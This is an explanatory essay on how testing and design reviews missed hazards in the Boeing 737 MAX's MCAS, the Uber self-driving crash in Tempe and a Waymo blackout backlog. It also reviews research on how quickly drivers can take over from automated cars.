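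Testing a single car would not have predicted the Waymo backlog, because a car that stops at a dark signal, asks for confirmation and proceeds when it gets an answer would pass every time. Waymo could have tested the assistance centre by sending it recorded scenes at the rate that hundreds of cars would produce in a blackout. It could have estimated a realistic rate for each car from the smaller outages. Waymo also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

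A load test would not reproduce the traffic jam, in which stalled cars delay other cars and police officers direct traffic by hand. SFMTA wants companies to prepare emergency plans, rehearse them with city agencies on paper and, where requested, on the road, and update them as their fleets grow. These measures would probably have helped more in the December failure than further testing of the cars, because Waymo's procedure had worked until too many cars needed it at once.

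## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design review that assumed fast pilots

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars requested more help than its assistants could give. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also relied on people, but they had to respond quickly. Boeing designed the aircraft on the assumption that if a piece of flight-control software pushed the nose down by mistake, the pilots would recognise this and correct it within about four seconds. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died.

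### What MCAS did

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose further up when it is already high. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that the aircraft flies steadily without constant pressure on the control column.

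MCAS responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out the original logic:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted, MCAS read the angle from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the angle exceeded a threshold, which depended on speed, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.
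3. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If they did so and the angle still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

With a working sensor, MCAS soon reversed its own input because lowering the nose reduced the measured angle of attack. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the measured angle stayed high, so MCAS started again after every correction by the pilots. MCAS was conventional automation with no learned component. It compared a reading with a stored value, and on both accident flights it correctly applied its rules to a false reading.

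At first, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

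Raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the pilots' speed much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would reach the old limit in just over two seconds and the new one in just over nine. Under the old limit, a pilot would face the same 0.6 degrees of movement whether they responded in four seconds or ten. Under the new limit, they would face 1.1 degrees after four seconds and 2.5 after ten.

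### Two crashes and one safe landing

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight that landed safely. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. At takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, switched on and stayed on. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself.

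The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, and the crew flew on, turning the trim wheel by hand. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB does not list the unwanted trim among the problems the captain reported.

On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew encountered the same fault. They trimmed against MCAS, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

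On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. He fully countered a second input, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed after the Lion Air crash.

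The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They could still trim with the hand wheel, but it gets harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and gets further out of trim. Two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds after these inputs, the nose-down trim began again. All 157 people on board died.

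### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing told the NTSB that it had used four assumptions about pilots:

- They readily recognise an unwanted control input and can override it with normal control movements, without a special procedure.
- They do not need exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to relieve increased control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
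- They follow the emergency procedures that they have memorised in training.

These assumptions were consistent with two US regulations on control systems, 14 CFR 25.671 and 25.672, and with the FAA's flight-test guide, AC 25-7C. The guide assumes that "the pilot will take immediate action to reduce or eliminate such forces".

The four-second figure comes from FAA guidance for test pilots, who must wait before correcting a deliberately induced failure, often one second to recognise it and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, observes that manufacturers seem to use these delays as a design assumption. For the MAX, the reasoning was that MCAS would move the stabiliser only a little over one degree in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome.

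The reviewers found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. People find it hard to keep up such attention for long. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight or drivers whose car suddenly signals them to take over.

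On these assumptions, Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and did not require a second sensor. The reasoning was partly circular, because Boeing justified the lower rating by relying on the pilots, then used that rating to justify the reliance.

For less common flight conditions, Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Because Boeing multiplied the failure probability by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for selecting flight tests, not for this safety calculation.

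### What Boeing tested and what it left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. Pilots could notice the trim wheel turning, the column getting heavier and the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts did not activate. It told the NTSB that it was evaluating the response to the stabiliser's movement, regardless of the cause.

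That would be a sensible way to test an automatic monitor like the F-16's, which responds to a dive whatever its cause. It is less suitable for pilots, because the cause determines which other alarms they must handle. The accident crews had to notice the trim while several instruments were showing false readings.

In late 2012, a test pilot in Boeing's simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents, but Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief engineer, replied that runaway trim would always be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. This is true, but the test also showed that a trained pilot might intervene too late.

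Boeing's analysis of sensor failures considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing rated this catastrophic but accepted it as extremely improbable. It did not redo the analysis after adding MCAS, which could turn one false reading into a catastrophe. Suppose each sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors will do so in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. MCAS needed only the one-in-100,000 event. (These rates are invented.)

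Boeing also judged several false activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed that pilots would fully re-trim after each. If they left 0.3 degrees uncorrected each time, eight activations would leave the stabiliser 2.4 degrees out of position, almost as far as one full activation with no correction. In June 2016, after a test pilot reported that MCAS was countering the pilot's trim, a Boeing engineer wrote that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". The engineer did not otherwise consider this a safety issue, and participants in a meeting two days later decided against a redesign to deal with false sensor readings.

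The pilots were the fallback, but most had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had removed mention of it from the draft crew manual in early 2016. A month after the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told the union for American Airlines pilots that Boeing had designed MCAS to work with a trained pilot as one system. A union official objected that the Lion Air crew had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

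### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots to stop runaway trim by using the cutout switches and leaving them off for the rest of the flight. According to FlightGlobal, the directive did not mention MCAS. The agency had already decided that the permanent remedy was to change MCAS. On 3 December, it estimated that if pilots had the directive but Boeing never made that change, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life. The House committee's staff put the rate at one crash every two years for 30 years.

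The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (AIN, 2019) gives the time limit for that response as ten seconds. At a 1% failure rate, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations. If one crew in ten failed, those activations would cause 150 crashes.

By then, two crews were known to have faced a false activation, and one had crashed. If one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one crash in two activations is about 2%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, because neither crew had the directive, and the first flight might have gone unnoticed without the second. But the FAA had reason to doubt how much a directive would help. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, it ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that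 an FAA inspector was later on board when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks.

The estimate may not have seemed to require a grounding because the FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019, and a crash before then looked unlikely. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be roughly one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The few hundred MAXs in service would fly about 240 aircraft-years between December and July, so the chance of a crash before the repair would be about one in 40. If half of the crews failed, the expected number of crashes would instead be 1.2. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 97 days after the FAA completed its estimate.

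Boeing told FlightGlobal that its analysis agreed with the FAA's. It also said an FAA review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the software changed. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, defended the decision on similar grounds at a congressional hearing reported by Aerospace America. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

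Field monitoring had worked quickly until that decision. The FAA knew about the faulty sensor and MCAS within days, and within five weeks it had a forecast of further crashes. The review team recommended that after a fatal crash the FAA consider tolerating only 10% to 25% of the usual risk while it waits for a repair. This would make a grounding more likely, but the calculated risk would still depend on the assumption about pilots. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a later National Academies review of the FAA's method, which made 13 recommendations. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the reviewers.

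### Comparing the two sensors

The FAA (2021) lists the use of a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues in the conclusions of its review of the repaired aircraft. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they differ too much. It also stops MCAS from repeatedly pushing the nose down while the reading stays high.

The comparison is a very simple run-time monitor. If *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the two readings and *θ* is the largest difference allowed, the software disables MCAS when

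|*α*₁ − *α*₂| > *θ*

The two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so any limit on disagreement well below 20 degrees would have kept MCAS off on all three. Each aircraft already had both sensors, and its flight recorder stored the difference between them. The disagreement also began before the crews retracted the flaps, so the monitor would have detected it before MCAS could act.

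With only two sensors, the monitor cannot identify the faulty one, but it doesn't need to, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The review team tried tight high-speed turns in a simulator with MCAS off and noted nothing unsafe, though the session was limited. A function the aircraft needed all the time would be harder to protect and might require a third sensor, so that two could outvote a faulty one.

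The monitor compares the two sensors, so it would miss a fault that affected both in the same way, such as ice holding them at the same angle. A single faulty sensor can also still set off the stick shaker and other alarms, even if MCAS stays off. The monitor therefore does not replace the seven recommendations the NTSB made in September 2019. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure may cause when assuming that pilots will respond to it quickly. It also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

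### Could Boeing have found the hazard before release?

The hazard was arguably hard to find before the aircraft entered service. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and certification focused on the parts that had changed and those affected by the changes. Pilots' reactions to surprise are also hard to test, because pilots in a simulator expect something to fail. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA concluded that the certification had complied with the rules.

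The evidence that Boeing could have found the problem is stronger. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House committee's staff cite a count of at least 140 cases of damaged sensors on US aircraft since the early 1990s, from causes such as bird strikes and airport equipment. Boeing had also built a safer MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, had less power to push the nose down, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The MAX version lacked these protections, but Boeing's engineers did not regard it as new, partly because the tanker already had MCAS.

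Engineers could have tested pilots' responses directly, at fairly low cost, by feeding a false sensor reading into a realistic simulator and putting ordinary airline crews in it without telling them what would fail. If one crew in three responded too slowly, testing eight crews would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one crew fail. If one in ten did, it would have taken 29 crews. Confirming the FAA's later figure of 99 in 100 would have taken about 300 crews with none failing. That is a large experiment, but it requires far less testing than the billions of flight hours needed to demonstrate the reliability of an aircraft's critical systems, because engineers can cause the sensor failure instead of waiting for it.

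Boeing therefore seems to have missed the hazard mainly because it had not tested its assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. Simulator tests would still have left some doubt about how crews respond in real danger, but a failure rate of one in ten would have been reason enough to connect the second sensor.

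## The Uber crash in Tempe: a person as the last check

Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a fault within about four seconds. Uber expected even more of the people supervising its self-driving test cars, who had to notice an emergency, usually without an alert from the car, and act in whatever time was left. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

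Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system in the car, a Volvo XC90. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, had to watch the road and the system and take over if necessary. She was on the second lap of an 11-mile test loop, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

### The last six seconds

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's final investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, and the car was traveling at about 44 mph.

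| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle again, still stationary |
| 3.9 | It predicts that this vehicle will drive along the lane to the left of the car |
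| 3.8 to 2.7 | Her class alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | It predicts that the bicycle will travel along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency, but suppresses braking |
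| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It predicted most objects' paths from their earlier positions and a likely goal based on their class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the likely goal was to continue along it. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

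The software reclassified Herzberg so often that it rarely had any history of her movement to use. She took about 2.4 seconds to cross the 13.6-foot lane next to the car's, a walking pace of roughly 1.7 metres a second. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it would have had 1.7 seconds of sideways movement to use by the time she entered that lane. The car was then 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's gentle braking limits. Instead, the software later took her for a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

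### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. If the hazard remained, the car braked up to its limits if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

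Uber added the suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB does not say that needless braking caused any of those crashes.

Removing the suppression alone would have changed little. When the software recognised the emergency, it could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits, so it would only have sounded the alert and begun slowing a second earlier. The limits themselves, and the rule against braking merely to soften an impact, mattered more. The logged speeds put the car about 22 metres from her at that moment, which gives these rough estimates:

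| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| As hard as Uber's limits allowed | 30–35 mph |
| Same maximum, building up four times as fast | 20–25 mph |
| As hard as the car could brake on that road | About 10 mph |

After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast, removed the suppression and allowed the car to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

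The Volvo also came with a system that could brake for pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, giving her time to walk clear in 17 of them and reducing the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

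Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours the system on a dark road. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had therefore switched off a ready-made monitor and fallback, leaving both tasks to a person. The technical obstacle was real, but by December 2018 Uber had solved it by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

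### What a design review could have found

Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks but had not made handling this hazard a requirement for its software. The software did not include such a crossing among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could predict one only from a person's movement, and only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing this way, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely.

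A reviewer could have found the problem with discarded positions by asking what happens to an object's predicted path when its class changes. Engineers could also have found it in simulation by changing objects' classes at random. The braking rules were deliberate choices, which any reviewer of the design could have questioned. The only thing Uber might have needed road testing to learn was how unreliably its software would classify a person pushing a bicycle at night. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

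Uber had an operator in the car because an experimental system will have faults that its developers have not yet found. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera in the car recorded her looking down towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for the car to travel about 530 metres at 45 mph.

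The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure assumes the operator first saw her from 74 metres away, as the car came out of a bend. It is probably too low. The calculation subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. With that corrected, the operator would have had about 2.6 seconds. That may be enough for someone already watching the road, but people who have to look up first often need longer, as the takeover experiments in the next section show.

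### Why people are bad at watching reliable machines

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave the tasks they cannot automate to people. Operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, but much of the argument applies to a test car.

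People's attention declines when little happens. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour, though they still reported most of them. Citing these experiments, Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. That is too strong, but even a modest increase in missed events matters when one of them may be a pedestrian.

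Researchers now recreate these conditions in driving studies. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, about as long as Vasquez had gone without driving manually. Participants only had to monitor the road and report how sleepy they were. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) studied whether talking to an AI system could reduce fatigue in people riding repetitive laps of a test track in an automated vehicle with nothing to do. *When Context Dominates* (2026) combines driving measurements with heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, aiming to build monitors that adapt to the driver's state.

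*Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which drivers looked less at the centre of the road during automated driving and were more tired at higher levels of automation. They also responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even when an alert sounded.

Complacency explains what Vasquez did better than declining attention does, because she started the show before the car reached a public road. Researchers use the term to mean monitoring an automated system less closely than necessary, usually because it seldom fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

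In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures. Vasquez had a competing task, watching the show, and had already completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode.

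People also lose skills that they do not use. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become inexperienced, yet must take over just when the process is behaving unusually. Operators also need to know what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, while Vasquez had about one second. Lack of driving practice probably mattered little in Tempe, since braking hard takes little skill, but she did not know what was on the road in front of her.

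In one respect, Vasquez's task was easier than many that Bainbridge described. Bainbridge noted that operators cannot easily check a computer that makes better decisions than they do, but Vasquez could have recognised a pedestrian more reliably than Uber's software.

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If designers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. By this standard, Uber should not have relied on an operator to deal with an emergency that its software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact.

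### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to record unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

If two people each independently looked away a third of the time, both would be looking away a ninth of the time. The actual benefit of a second person is harder to calculate because that person often had to look at the laptop. But an operator would probably have been much less willing to watch television beside a colleague.

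Uber's cars already had cameras that recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

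The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving group had an inadequate safety culture. The group had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

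When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and limited each person's driving time to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The system is in effect a run-time monitor for the operator. It can detect someone looking at a phone, but it may miss someone who is facing the road and thinking about something else.

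### Was the operator to blame?

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Several facts strengthened the case against her. She had completed Uber's training, which covered its ban on phones and the risk of pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Watching the road was her main task, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show she had not.

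Vasquez also told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to ABC15. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres) away. This was an easier task than Vasquez's, though, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian.

Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports the objection that prosecutors were holding Vasquez, the operator, accountable but not her employer or the car's designers. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, argues that the police ignored the well-documented decline in people's performance when they supervise self-driving vehicles. It also says that the NTSB described this decline but contradicted its own analysis by blaming Vasquez. That criticism goes too far, because the agency's finding of probable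 cause does not assign legal blame and also lists Uber's failures.

The research on attention would better defend an operator who had been watching the road and still missed Herzberg. It helps explain why Vasquez was tempted to look away, but it does not show that she was unable to leave her phone in her bag. It is strong evidence against Uber, which should have expected some of the 254 operators it employed in Tempe to stop paying attention and had already caught operators using phones. According to Streetsblog USA, the company acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the job would be. Uber's responsibility does not remove Vasquez's, but prosecuting only the operator addressed just part of the cause.

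The case never went to trial. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15 reports that the original charge carried a minimum of one year in prison, and that under the plea agreement her offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

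## Takeover experiments and the ten-second rule

Vasquez had to notice the emergency in Tempe for herself. A Level 3 car should sound an alert when it needs its driver to take over, and until then the driver may read or watch a film. This is safe only if people can return to driving in the time available. Researchers have measured how long that takes in well over a hundred experiments. The UN rule for such cars normally gives the driver at least ten seconds after the alert before the car begins to stop by itself.

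### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car and does a task other than driving. When an alert sounds, the researchers record when the volunteer first looks at the road, when they first steer or brake, and how well they carry out the manoeuvre.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), tested 32 BMW employees this way. The car drove at 120 km/h (75 mph) on a three-lane freeway while the drivers did a demanding visual task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it sounded an alert. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and the alert sounded. Half of the drivers were five seconds from the crash and half were seven. The next lane was empty. A second group drove the same route by hand and got no alert.

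The results below exclude four drivers in the automated cars who paid unusual attention to the road. Figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers of automated cars | 15 | 13 |
| First braking after the alert | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First steering after the alert | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration, automated cars | 6.8 m/s² (3.3) | 5.7 m/s² (3.9) |
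| Peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² (1.5) | 1.8 m/s² (0.5) |

Drivers who had two more seconds spent about one of them before braking and kept the other for the manoeuvre itself.

### Why takeover times vary

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most studies tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what slows people down.

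| Change in conditions | Effect on the average time |
|---|---|
| A longer warning | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s |
| An audible alert instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

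Some of these figures come from only four or five studies. Age made no clear difference, although some experiments compared people in their twenties with people aged about 70.

Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they get a longer warning, which makes it hard to settle on a single takeover time. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies. For the most common warnings of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, it found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects the warnings that experimenters chose to give, and a carmaker that based the length of its own warning on that average would be reasoning in a circle.

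Eriksson and Stanton also ran an experiment without an emergency, since most real takeovers will probably be routine, such as leaving a motorway. Their 26 drivers took longer to resume control than drivers in the earlier studies. When the drivers had been reading a newspaper, their times were longer still and varied more.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) reports times for unhurried takeovers by 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 in a Tesla on English motorways. The table converts these times to distances at a steady 30 m/s (67 mph).

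| | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average in Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 s | 81 m |
| Motorway, median | 3.1 s | 92 m |
| Simulator, median | 4.6 s | 137 m |
| UN minimum before the car normally begins to stop | 10 s | 300 m |
| Motorway, slowest | 15.4 s | 462 m |
| Simulator, slowest | 25.8 s | 773 m |

The drivers with the slowest times might have reacted faster in an emergency. The researchers had told them to take over only when they felt it was safe, so a long delay may have been caution. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish how fast people can take over from how fast they think they need to.

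### The slowest drivers

A warning that suits the average driver fails everybody who needs longer, and the average gives little idea of how many people that is. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are fairly short and a few are very long. The share of drivers who need more than *t* seconds is

1 − Φ[(ln *t* − ln *m*)/*σ*]

where *m* is the median, *σ* sets the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two groups of drivers who both average 2.72 seconds. If *σ* is 0.4, the standard deviation is 1.1 seconds and about one driver in 3,600 needs more than ten seconds. If *σ* is 0.6, the standard deviation is 1.8 seconds and the share is about one in 150.

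I chose those values for illustration.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' results measures how average takeover times differ between experiments and conditions. It can't be used as *σ*, which measures how much people differ under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a higher average usually had a wider spread.

Experiments of the usual size cannot measure such a small share directly. If all 28 drivers in an experiment took over in time, the failure-free rule in the second section would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten drivers would fail to do so. Even 4,556 successes in a single identical test would only lower that limit to about one in 1,500. Zhang and colleagues add that average takeover times exclude drivers who never responded, who matter most for safety. They conclude that their analysis cannot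 establish how long a warning has to be.

### Acting before understanding

Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes, which may be before they know what is happening. Gold and Bengler (2014), using the same two warning times, found that drivers looked at the road within a second of the alert and had their hands on the wheel within two. Drivers take longer to work out whether the next lane is free.

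In the 2013 experiment, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the lane empty, and Gold and colleagues note that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions with either warning time. Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The manual drivers avoided the crash much more gently, even though they had no alert. Drivers of automated cars braked or swerved harder with seven seconds than manual drivers did with five, though there were only 13 manual drivers to compare them with. Unlike someone who has been driving, a person looking up from a tablet doesn't know roughly where the other cars are, and tends to brake to gain time, which can endanger the traffic behind.

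Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed drivers for a minute after they regained control of a simulated car at about 70 mph. The car handed over control every six minutes in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. In both drives, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, and a car at that speed travels more than a kilometre in that time. (The paper reports results for 37 drivers, but 46 took part and 12 had missing data, which would leave 34.) The extra weaving within the lane shows that drivers had not fully recovered when they first touched the controls, though it is not necessarily dangerous.

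### Simulators and real motorways

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used real cars. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. The drivers in the Tesla took over about 1.5 seconds faster than those in the simulator. But they had received extra training, and they could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk. The simulator responded only to a button on the central display, which may account for some of the difference.

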